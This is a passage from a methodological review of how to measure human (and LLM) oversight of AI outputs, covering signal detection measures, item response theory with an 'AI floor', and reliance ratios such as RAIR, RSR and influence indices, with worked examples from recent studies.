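| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the interfaces. But in every interface that showed a recommendation, people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Those who knew more about the task had a higher d' but did not differ in criterion, which Benk and Miller take as a sign that expertise does not protect against the shift in criterion.

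The study counts a hit when a participant finds a theme that is present, whether or not the AI found it, so it does not measure error-catching directly. A participant catches the AI's error by answering "absent" when the AI wrongly reports a theme, or "present" when it wrongly reports none. A greater readiness to say "present" therefore makes the first kind of error harder to catch and the second easier. Finding out whether people caught more or fewer errors would require sorting their answers by whether the AI was right. With ten test puzzles and an AI that was 70% accurate, each participant would have seen only about three wrong recommendations.

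It is also unclear whether the "hidden bias" did harm. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so participants were very reluctant to report a theme. The groups with recommendations moved towards 0, which would be the best criterion if half of the puzzles contained a theme and misses and false alarms were equally bad.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did count a hit as the rejection of a wrong output, but their overseers were five large language models (LLMs). Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and a customer review that exposed the fault was always in view. Chen and colleagues varied the procedural trace, the account that came with a recommendation of how the assistant had supposedly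 reached and checked it. The most elaborate trace specifically claimed to have verified the very requirement that a faulty recommendation broke. They also varied whether the reviews carried a label with the name of the restaurant. The five models returned 4,551 usable judgements, about half of them on reviews without labels. Pooled over the models, the results for that half looked like this:

| Trace | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
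|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false verification | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Overseers rejected more correct work as the trace grew more detailed, even though it gave a confident account of careful checking. The odds of a false rejection rose by 44% with each step up in detail. Most of the increase came from three of the models. Qwen3-next-80b went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while two Claude models from Anthropic changed by about 10 percentage points. Labels on the reviews cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds, but false rejections still rose with the detail of the trace in the three models behind most of the increase.

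Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion moved but d' did not. The evidence for a rise in false alarms is solid, but the claim about d' is weaker because the hit rate was at its ceiling. The models missed about four of some 285 faulty recommendations when they saw no trace, and none when they saw the detailed trace. If they had also missed four with the detailed trace, d' would have dropped to about 1.9 instead of rising to 2.66. The 2.66 also depends partly on the log-linear correction, which would give about 3.3 with ten times as many trials and still no misses. Testing whether a trace affects the models' ability to spot errors would require errors that they sometimes miss.

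The experiment also shows why the criterion has to suit the AI's error rate. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half of the work is flawed, the detailed trace is worth having only if a miss is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how human overseers would respond to such traces.

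### Unequal variance, uneven errors and few trials

The formula for d' separates discernment from readiness to reject only if the two bell curves have the same width, and often they don't. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, examined 11 datasets in which people reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. The curve for "present" was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as the curve for "absent". With curves like these, d' is too high for people with a strict criterion and too low for people with a loose one. One simulated observer, whose true sensitivity was 1.18, got a d' of 1.33 with a strict criterion and 0.67 with a loose one. A study of interfaces that shift the criterion could therefore report a change in d' even though discernment stayed the same.

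An alternative measure, d_a, allows for the difference in width. If σ is the standard deviation of the curve for wrong outputs divided by that for correct ones, then

d_a = [σ z(H) − z(FA)] × √(2 / (1 + σ²))

With σ = 1.5, A's sensitivity falls from 1.39 to 0.99 and B's from 1.71 to 1.44. B's lead grows because the ordinary formula had favoured A's stricter criterion.

Unequal widths are likely in oversight because an AI's errors range from the absurd to the nearly invisible, so the suspicion they arouse will vary widely. In an extreme case, half of the errors are blatant and half are subtle. Suppose an overseer catches all the blatant errors but rejects only 5% of the subtle ones, the same rate at which she rejects correct answers. Her hit rate is 52.5% and her d' is 1.71, the same as B's, even though she cannot detect subtle errors. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects 20% of both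 correct answers and subtle errors, her d' drops to 1.10, although her ability to spot errors has not changed. With a better AI that made only the subtle errors, her d' would be zero. Researchers can guard against this problem by grading errors for difficulty in advance and reporting a hit rate for each grade.

d' is also hard to measure precisely when the AI makes few errors. If a participant reviews 20 answers from a 90%-accurate AI, only two are wrong. With the log-linear correction, each error she catches raises her d' by 0.97, three times the difference between A and B. Pooling many participants' answers before computing d' gives a more stable estimate, but a biased one if their criteria differ. For example, two people who both have a d' of 2.0, with criteria of −1 and 1, produce a pooled d' of 1.28.

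### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A researcher cannot estimate σ from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, but she can if overseers rate each answer on a scale, for example from 1 (certainly correct) to 6 (certainly wrong). She first counts only the 6s as rejections and calculates the two rates, then counts the 5s and 6s, and so on. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) calls each rating level a "virtual criterion". Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The slope of this curve estimates 1/σ when both axes are converted with the z function.

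The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious to the overseer than a randomly chosen correct one. Under the equal-variance model, this area would be 0.84 for A and 0.89 for B. According to Wixted, it is often more robust than d' for applied work because it hardly depends on the shape of the curves.

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different criteria. A sound measure should find a significant difference in only 5% of such experiments. Percent correct and d' did so far too often in many scenarios. The area under the ROC curve, computed without assuming any particular distribution, also varied with the criterion, because straight lines between a few observed points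 cut off part of the area by an amount that depends on where the criterion places those points. d_a separated sensitivity from bias under almost all of the conditions they tried. Since AI interfaces do seem to shift people's criteria, d_a looks like the safer choice for comparing them, although the simulations used models of memory, and suspicion of an AI's output may follow different curves.

Confidence ratings help only if they track the strength of the evidence. Qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, so its ratings add almost no information to its decisions. Miyoshi and colleagues suggest using response times where ratings are impractical, on the principle that people decide faster when the evidence is strong. In their data, the two methods gave average d_a values of 1.36 and 1.43. Response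 times are harder to use in oversight experiments, because a long answer takes longer to read however obvious its mistake.

Wixted also describes a design that removes the criterion. The researcher shows participants two answers, one of them wrong, and asks which one is wrong. Percent correct is then an adequate measure of discernment. But overseers in practice rarely get two answers and a guarantee that one is wrong, so a good score on this test doesn't show how often they would reject a single bad answer from an AI that is usually right.

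## How much a joint score reveals about the person

A hit rate doesn't account for how hard each error was to spot. Item response theory, which psychometricians have developed since the 1950s for school and aptitude tests, corrects for this by estimating each question's difficulty together with each person's ability. It also measures how much a single answer reveals about the person who gave it, which may be very little when an AI can supply the answer.

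### Ability, difficulty and information

The theory gives each question a curve that shows how the chance of success rises with a person's ability, written θ. The two-parameter logistic model uses this curve:

F(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With a = 1, a person succeeds 73% of the time if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% of the time if it is one unit below. Researchers usually choose the unit so that ability has a standard deviation of 1 in the population.

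On a multiple-choice test, even people who know nothing get some questions right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a lower asymptote, c, which is the success rate that the curve approaches as ability falls:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

*Optimal Item Calibration in the Context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* uses this model for a multiple-choice test. One way to read the formula is that a person knows the answer with probability F(θ) and otherwise guesses, with probability c of being right.

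Fisher information measures how precisely an answer locates a person's ability:

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / (P(θ)[1 − P(θ)])

P′(θ) is the slope of the curve, so the numerator is large when a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the success rate. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. If answers to different questions are independent once ability is taken into account, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. Forty questions with a = 1 and no lower asymptote, all at the person's own level, contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 10 and a standard error of about 0.32.

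### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues apply the three-parameter model to tests that allow AI. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing such a test as a commercial product. The AI floor is the success rate of the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill the test is meant to measure, such as pasting the task into an AI and sending back its reply. If people who can do the human part of the task always pass, and everyone else uses that strategy, the chance of passing follows the three-parameter formula, with the AI floor as c.

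Compared with the same question without a floor, the question keeps this share of its information:

κ(θ) = 1 − c / P(θ)

For a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty, F is one half and the share becomes (1 − c)/(1 + c). Its inverse is the number of questions needed to do the work of one question without a floor:

| AI floor | Information kept | Questions needed | Standard error from 40 questions |
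|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19 | 1.38 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 99 | 3.15 |

At a floor of 0.9, complete skill raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points over no skill, so the curve is a tenth as steep as it would be with a floor of zero. Answers also vary less because nearly everyone passes, but this offsets only part of the loss in precision. With 40 questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is then larger than the standard deviation of ability in the population.

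The floor removes more information about less able people. With a floor of 0.5, a question keeps 44% of its information about someone who has an 80% chance of doing the human part, but only 17% about someone who has a 20% chance. This is a problem for studies of training, whose participants often start with little skill.

The assumption behind the formula is a simplification. Peh and colleagues concede that real candidates mix strategies, edit parts of the AI's reply and sometimes fail tasks they could do. Research also suggests that guessing can involve skill. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* notes that guesses often succeed less frequently than chance would predict, probably because people use some judgement even when they guess. Weak candidates are drawn to wrong options, while stronger ones may guess better than chance. Likewise, an overseer who can't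 locate an error may have a hunch that something is wrong, so her fallback would involve some skill.

### Measuring the floor before the test

Psychometricians usually estimate c from the answers of many test-takers. Researchers can measure the AI floor before anyone takes the test by running the low-effort strategy repeatedly with the same AI model and counting how often it passes. If none of n runs passes, the 95% upper bound on the floor is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n. Five failures show only that the floor is below 0.45, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 0.10. Peh and colleagues screen their own new questions with five runs, which, by their own calculation, is too few to establish a low floor.

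The result also depends on which strategy the researcher tries. In October 2026, Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations with a commercial language model while designing their first 16 questions. Ten of the questions met their standard against a candidate who pastes in the task and returns the reply. Only three of those ten met it in every condition against stronger strategies, such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message to the AI. Some familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect. The AI detected two conflicting figures in all 10 runs, and it corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs where it had the source document. An online participant in an oversight experiment might therefore catch errors with no skill of her own by consulting a second chatbot.

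The floor depends on the model as well as the question, so a new model can raise or lower it. Peh and colleagues therefore treat a change of model as a change of test, which requires new floors for the affected questions and a way to link the old scores to the new. Small changes to the materials can also move the floor. In one task, the AI's reply usually contained a fault that a careful person would remove. Adding six facts to the materials did not change the person's job, but it cut the frequency of the fault from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10. This raised the floor for a plain copier from about 0.1 to 0.6, which would reduce the information kept from 82% to 25%. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs.

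Peh and colleagues use two kinds of question that are less vulnerable. In the first, they switch the AI off and ask candidates about the work they have just submitted. In the second, they release an essential fact only after the task has begun. Someone who pastes everything into the AI at the start can't pass the second kind, however good the AI is, but someone who relays each new message to it still might.

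### When the AI's answer is fixed

In most oversight experiments, participants see a fixed AI answer instead of prompting the AI themselves, and the easiest strategy is to accept it. On a question with one right answer, a participant who does this scores 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score is the floor for that question, and if the AI is 90% accurate, the floors average 90% across all questions.

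If the floor, meaning the lowest chance anyone has of passing a question, is 1, everyone passes and the question provides no information about the person, while a question with a floor of 0 keeps all its information. On this model, if a 90%-accurate AI gives 100 answers in an experiment, only the 10 it gets wrong measure the overseers.

Under this model, a researcher who records only the total number of correct decisions also loses information. For people whose ability matches the difficulty, the total from 100 questions with a floor of 0.9 yields as much information as 5.3 questions without a floor. Scoring the AI's ten wrong answers separately yields as much as 10 questions without a floor, from the same data. For weaker overseers, who would catch only one error in five, separate scoring yields 4.6 times as much information as the total.

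### What correct answers add

Signal detection theory does use the other 90 answers. The AI-floor model allows no false alarms, because it assumes that skilled people pass and everyone else accepts the AI's answer. But real overseers do reject correct answers, as the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies did. The AI-floor model would give overseer B, who rejects 60% of wrong answers, the same ability as someone who rejects 60% of all answers, whether right or wrong, and so has a d' of zero. Peh and colleagues do not rely on the model to score checking tasks.

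The conflict comes from two different accounts of how a person judges an answer. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* describes the same divide in memory research. Signal detection theory treats recognition as a matter of degree, whereas threshold models assume that a person either recognises something or has to guess. The AI-floor model is a threshold model in which a person who has to guess always accepts the answer.

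A small change makes room for false alarms. Suppose that an overseer recognises an answer as sound or flawed with probability F, the same for both kinds, and that when she can't tell, she rejects it with probability g. Then:

H = F + (1 − F)g

FA = (1 − F)g

The floor is now g for wrong answers and 1 − g for correct ones. If g is 0.1, a wrong answer keeps, at its own difficulty, 82% of the information it would provide without a floor, and a correct one keeps 5%. In a set of 100 answers from a 90%-accurate AI, the ten wrong ones therefore provide as much information as 8.2 questions without a floor, and the 90 correct ones as much as 4.7. These figures assume that the researcher knows g. If she has to estimate it from the same answers, they provide less information about F.

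Subtracting the second equation from the first gives F = H − FA. Memory researchers call this difference "corrected recognition", and Levi and colleagues advise against it too. Combining the two theories is more promising. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) extended signal detection theory to items whose difficulty is not known in advance and applied it to face-perception tasks with visually impaired people. A comparable model for oversight could estimate each overseer's sensitivity and criterion, and the difficulty of each AI answer.

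### Separate abilities alone and with an AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses item response theory to estimate people's ability with and without an AI. The data come from an experiment in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine more with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some had to answer each of the nine questions themselves before opening the chat. Everyone earned ten cents per correct answer. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people.

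Their model works with the logit of the success rate, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

Alone: logit P = θ − β

With an AI: logit P = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is a person's ability when working alone, and κ is her ability when working with an AI. β is a question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when they have the AI. The model has no lower asymptote, so a question that the AI can solve only counts as easier.

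Riedl and Weidmann compared this two-ability model with one that gives each person a single ability, by testing how well each predicted answers not used to fit it. The two-ability model did clearly better, by 50.9 units of expected log predictive density (standard error 10.2). Part of this advantage may arise because the two-ability model can also allow for a narrower spread of ability with an AI. The variance of ability was 1.39 alone and 0.58 with an AI.

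Riedl and Weidmann take this drop to show that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers, although they note that strong performers also had less room to improve. An AI floor could produce a similar drop without changing anyone's skill. Suppose two people would succeed on 30% and 70% of questions alone. With a floor of 0.6, they would succeed on 72% and 88%. The gap between them on the logit scale would shrink from 1.69 to 1.05, a 62% fall in variance. A researcher who fitted a model without a floor would mistake this for a real convergence in ability.

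A common floor would not change how people rank, so the correlation between ability alone and ability with AI is better evidence that the two differ. Riedl and Weidmann estimate it at 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. But this estimate uses only three solo questions per person, which they acknowledge is too few to rank individuals. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). For comparison, ability on one set of three solo questions correlated at 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98) with ability on another. The two abilities therefore probably differ, but by less than the 0.34 correlation suggests.

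### Whether people merely copied

People who copied the AI more often would have scored higher with it, so their willingness to copy could be mistaken for ability. Riedl and Weidmann tried to rule this out in several ways. When they controlled for how well the AI did alone on each question, the standard deviation of people's gains from the AI fell by only 27%. People also improved by 0.80 on the logit scale on questions the AI could not solve by itself, compared with 1.40 on questions it could solve.

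Both tests depend on how one measures what the AI can do alone. Riedl and Weidmann put accuracy alone at 71% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama and 55.5% for people. The two AI figures match the scores that Chang and colleagues obtained by making each model reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues also let the models answer freely, as a chatbot does, and those scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, come to about 87% for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama. People working with GPT-4o were right about 78% of the time, so they did worse than they would have by giving it the full question and copying its answer. People working with Llama scored between 69% and 73%, which is better than they would have done by copying.

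The chatbot could therefore solve many of the questions that the AI supposedly could not. GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school mathematics questions right when limited to answering with a letter and 85% when it could write out its reasoning. A participant could improve on such questions just by copying the chatbot's answers. In one of Chang and colleagues' pilot studies, 63 of the 66 answers that people changed from wrong to right matched what the AI had told them.

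Another test used the participants who first answered alone. Riedl and Weidmann took 1,395 cases in which only one of the two answers, the person's first answer or the AI's, was correct. They added the rate at which people kept a correct answer to the rate at which they adopted a correct one from the AI. The two rates would sum to 1 if people chose without regard to who was right. The sum was 1.47, compared with about 1.14 for the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. But this test again used the letter-only scores to decide which questions the AI got wrong. If the chatbot gave the right answer to such a question, a participant who copied it would appear to have kept a correct answer despite bad advice. Riedl and Weidmann made some allowance for classifying the AI by question, and the sum still exceeded 1 by about 0.45, but they do not appear to have used the free-text scores for this test.

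A later analysis does use the free-text scores, from 50 runs of each model on each question. When the person and the AI would probably both have been wrong alone, together they did 4.6 percentage points better (0.9 to 8.1) than if they had always followed whichever was more likely to be right. This is better evidence that people did more than copy, though part of the gain may still have come from choosing well between two answers, which is itself a form of oversight.

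### Ability with an AI and overseer skill

Riedl and Weidmann define ability with an AI broadly, to include deciding what to delegate, writing the prompt, asking for clarification and judging whether to accept the reply. Overseer skill covers judging whether to accept the reply and correcting errors.

A joint score depends on more than how well a person checks answers. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong, although the model always answered it correctly when given the full text. The chatbot had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, often because the participant had asked a different question or left out essential information. Someone who writes poor prompts would score badly here, even though she may be excellent at checking a finished answer.

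Riedl and Weidmann also had a language model rate each participant's prompts for signs that the person was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with the AI and got more helpful replies from it, but the link between ratings and how well people did on their own was weaker and uncertain. This suggests that skill at getting good output from the AI is a substantial part of the trait.

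Overseer skill should help most where the AI is wrong, so the pattern across questions is even harder to reconcile with it. Riedl and Weidmann isolated the part of people's ability with an AI that is unrelated to their solo ability, and found that it helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. They conclude that this part does not consist mainly of correcting the AI's mistakes. Checking may still be part of it, since people who gained more on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on the others (a correlation of 0.80), but that comparison again relies on the letter-only scores.

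We also can't tell from the data whether there is a general skill of working with AI, let alone of overseeing it. Each participant answered questions from only one subject area, so nobody knows whether those who did well with an AI in mathematics would also have done well in moral reasoning. To measure a general skill of overseeing AI, a researcher would need to show everyone the same AI answers in several subjects and estimate how each person does when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann take a step towards this. They reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the advice was fixed, and separate each person's judgement from their tendency to defer.

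## Reliance ratios and decision-theoretic benchmarks

Researchers who want more detail than joint accuracy gives usually count how often people follow or reject the AI's advice and divide by the number of opportunities to do so. They seldom model a person's sensitivity or ability. Raees and Papangelis list 13 objective measures in the 22 studies they reviewed, and d' is not among them. The ratios are easy to compute, but several that share a name have different denominators.

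### Eight possible outcomes

In a sequential design, each decision has three parts: the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Each part is right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. In pattern 011, for example, the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person's final answer was right.

Suppose Cara answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that gets 80 of them right. She gets 70 right by herself, and her errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI agrees with her, she keeps her answer. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of appropriate reliance, which classify her decisions differently:

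| Pattern | Cara's decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
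| 011 | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, ten take the appropriateness view, and two take the dominance view, which concerns whether the AI's influence on people helps or harms their decisions.

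The traditional view ignores the first answer and counts a decision as appropriate whenever the final answer is right. On a yes-or-no task, the share of appropriate decisions therefore equals joint accuracy and has the same weakness. In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one display and 3.8 with another. But they found no evidence that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the AI depended on whether the AI was right (p = 0.387).

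*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) introduced the appropriateness view, which counts only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

### What each ratio counts

The most common measures, with Cara's scores and the number of studies that used each, are:

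| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Cara | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions | All decisions | 0.76 | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's | All decisions | 0.80 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer | Initial disagreements | 0.47 | 7 or 8 |
| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final estimate | Distance from first estimate to advice | n/a | 1 |
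| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers | 0.60 | 13 |
| Under-reliance | Correct AI answers rejected | Correct AI answers | 0.15 | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final decisions after a disagreement | Initial disagreements | 0.53 | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers put right after correct advice | Wrong first answers that met correct advice | 0.50 | 10 |
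| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Right first answers that met wrong advice | 0.57 | 9 |

(The review's text gives eight studies for the switch fraction, but its list has seven.)

Agreement and switching measure how much people follow the AI, but not whether they were right to follow it. Weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates, has the same limitation. It is the person's shift toward the AI's estimate divided by the initial gap between the two estimates. If someone values a car at $10,000, the AI estimates $14,000 and the person settles on $13,000, the weight is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. On a yes-or-no question, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined if the person and the AI agreed at the start.

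Over-reliance, as the table defines it, is one minus the hit rate, and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate, so a researcher can calculate d' from a study that reports both. Five of the 13 studies that measure over-reliance don't measure under-reliance. Three of those five report accuracy, from which a reader could calculate the false-alarm rate on a yes-or-no task. Without the false-alarm rate, a reader can't rule out that over-reliance fell only because people rejected more answers.

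The same name can also refer to different ratios. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that the person changed to wrong ones, divided by the total number of initial disagreements. By that formula, Cara's over-reliance is 6/38, or 0.16, instead of 0.60. Dividing the same six decisions by the 14 cases in which Cara was right and the AI was wrong would give 0.43. Over-reliance figures from different studies can't be meaningfully compared unless they use the same denominator.

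### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) proposed measuring appropriate reliance in two dimensions, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) became the standard pair. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in terms of the eight patterns are:

RAIR = N011 / (N011 + N010)

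RSR = N101 / (N101 + N100)

Here N011 is the number of decisions with pattern 011, and so on. A person who always picks the right side in a disagreement scores 1 on both ratios. The ratios are the rates of taking correct advice (t) and resisting wrong advice (k) from the formula for joint accuracy in a sequential design.

Neither ratio means much alone, because a person can raise RAIR to 1 by always switching and RSR to 1 by never switching. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered (by 0.3% to 32.9%, a 99% interval), but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation (by 1.0% to 24.6%, a 95% interval). People would produce this pattern if they simply became more willing to defer, yet reporting only RAIR would make it look like an improvement.

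Cara's two ratios sum to 1.07, barely more than the 1 that indiscriminate switching would give. She switches in 50% of the cases where the AI is right and 43% of the cases where it is wrong.

RSR also leaves out the errors that the overseer and the AI both make, which are some of the most important cases for oversight. Cara had made the same mistake as the AI on six of its 20 errors, and she did not challenge them. RSR excludes those six, so hers is 0.57 even though her hit rate is only 0.40. A hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's wrong diagnoses its doctors will stop needs the hit rate.

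### When training changes the denominator

RAIR covers only questions that the person initially gets wrong. If a training course changes which questions those are, the ratio can fall even though the person has improved on every kind of question.

Take 40 questions that a participant gets wrong before training and the AI gets right. Twenty are easy, and she switches to the AI's answer on 90% of them. The other 20 are hard, and she switches on 50%. After training she solves the easy ones unaided and switches on 60% of the hard ones:

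| | Easy questions | Hard questions | RAIR | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 of 20 switched | 10 of 20 switched | 28/40 = 0.70 | 28 of 40 |
| After training | 20 of 20 solved unaided | 12 of 20 switched | 12/20 = 0.60 | 32 of 40 |

The participant now solves the easy questions and makes better use of advice on the hard ones, yet her RAIR has dropped from 0.70 to 0.60. This is because the denominator no longer includes the easy questions, on which she was most willing to take advice, now that she can answer them herself. If the change were reversed, she would forget how to solve the easy questions and become worse at using advice on the hard ones, but her RAIR would rise by ten points.

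RSR can mislead in the same way. Suppose the AI gets 30 yes-or-no questions wrong. Before training, the participant gets ten of those questions right at first and keeps nine of those ten answers. Her RSR is 0.90 and her hit rate is 9/30, or 0.30. After training, she gets 20 right at first. She again keeps nine of the original ten, but is less sure of the ten new ones and keeps only six. Her RSR falls to 0.75 while her hit rate rises to 0.50.

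The switch fraction and accuracy after initial disagreement have the same flaw, since participants' first answers also determine the number of disagreements. Hit and false-alarm rates do not have this flaw if every participant sees the same AI answers, because participants' behaviour then cannot change the denominators.

The severity of the problem depends on when the intervention takes place. Training comes before the first answer, so it directly changes which questions enter the ratio. An explanation shown after the first answer cannot change that answer, but it may teach the participant something that affects her first answers to later questions. Researchers who test a training course can avoid the problem by sorting the questions by difficulty in advance, using other people's results. They can then report final accuracy at each level of difficulty, separately for right and wrong advice.

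### Influence metrics

In *Under what influence*, a separate paper from the one on complementarity, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how much an AI changes people's decisions and whether the changes improve them. They apply these measures to the same kinds of clinical task, from knee scans to endoscopy.

Two of the measures restate RSR and RAIR as odds ratios, with N as the total number of decisions:

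Automation bias = [N100 / (N − N100)] / [N101 / (N − N101)]

Self-anchoring bias = [N010 / (N − N010)] / [N011 / (N − N011)]

Automation bias exceeds 1 if wrong advice misleads people more often than they resist it. Self-anchoring bias exceeds 1 if they keep their own wrong answers more often than they accept correct advice. Cara scores 0.73 for automation bias and 1.0 for self-anchoring bias. The measures make it easy to see whether people tend to err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. The knee radiologists scored 0.02 for automation bias and 6.94 for self-anchoring bias, so they kept a wrong diagnosis about seven times as often as they let the AI correct it.

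Campagner and colleagues argue that these odds ratios are also more precise than RSR and RAIR because they use the whole sample. This gain is doubtful, because Cara's automation bias still depends on the 14 cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong. Using the variance formula from Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) in *Calibrating Reliance*, the standard error of the logarithm of her automation bias is 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the logarithm of the simple ratio of the six cases in which she was misled to the eight in which she resisted.

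A further measure, which both papers call appropriate reliance, combines everything in one number:

AR = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N111↑ + N000↓) / N

The arrows refer to changes in confidence, which are included because advice can have an effect without changing a person's answer. When the person and the AI are both right, the decision counts only if the person becomes more confident after seeing the advice. When both are wrong and the final answer is also wrong, it counts only if she becomes less confident.

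The score therefore depends heavily on how often people adjust their confidence ratings. With the same answers, Cara's AR is 0.20 if she never changes her rating and 0.82 if she always changes it in the approved direction. An expert who is already certain of a correct diagnosis cannot become more confident when the AI agrees, so she gets no credit for it. This helps explain how the knee radiologists could score only 0.28 although more than three-quarters of their final diagnoses were right. Cabitza and colleagues pool six studies, obtain an average AR of 0.28 and suggest treating values below 0.30 as poor, but a low value under this formula need not mean that clinicians used the advice badly.

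Campagner and colleagues then adjust AR for chance. Appropriate influence is 1 − (1 − AR)/(1 − E), where E is the AR they would expect if the person's decisions and the AI's were independent and confidence was equally likely to rise or fall. The influence index is the increase in chance-adjusted agreement with the AI between the first and final answers. Their results were:

| Study | Error odds without AI / with AI | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate influence | Influence index |
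|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 2.00 | 0.46 | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Electrocardiograms | 1.61 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Endoscopy | 1.21 | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Knee MRI | 1.06 | 0.28 | −0.59 | 0.00 |

Seeing the AI's advice helped the X-ray readers most, halving their odds of error, but their appropriate influence was worse than chance. The influence index ranks the studies in the same order as the improvement in decisions, but it measures persuasion, because it counts moves towards both right and wrong advice.

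The two papers also disagree on AR for what appear to be the same experiments. *Under what influence* gives the electrocardiogram study a score of 0.52, the highest of its four, while *Calibrating Reliance* gives it 0.17, the lowest of its six. For endoscopy, *Under what influence* reports a score of 0.51, while *Calibrating Reliance* splits the data into three studies with scores from 0.26 to 0.35. The papers handled confidence differently, which may explain the disagreement. Until researchers resolve it, the separate counts of the eight patterns are safer evidence than AR.

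### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

The ratios described so far judge each decision by whether it turned out to be right. But someone who follows an AI that is right in 90% of similar cases has chosen sensibly, even if the AI is wrong this time. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) partly allow for this by defining appropriate reliance as relying on the AI where it is more accurate than humans.

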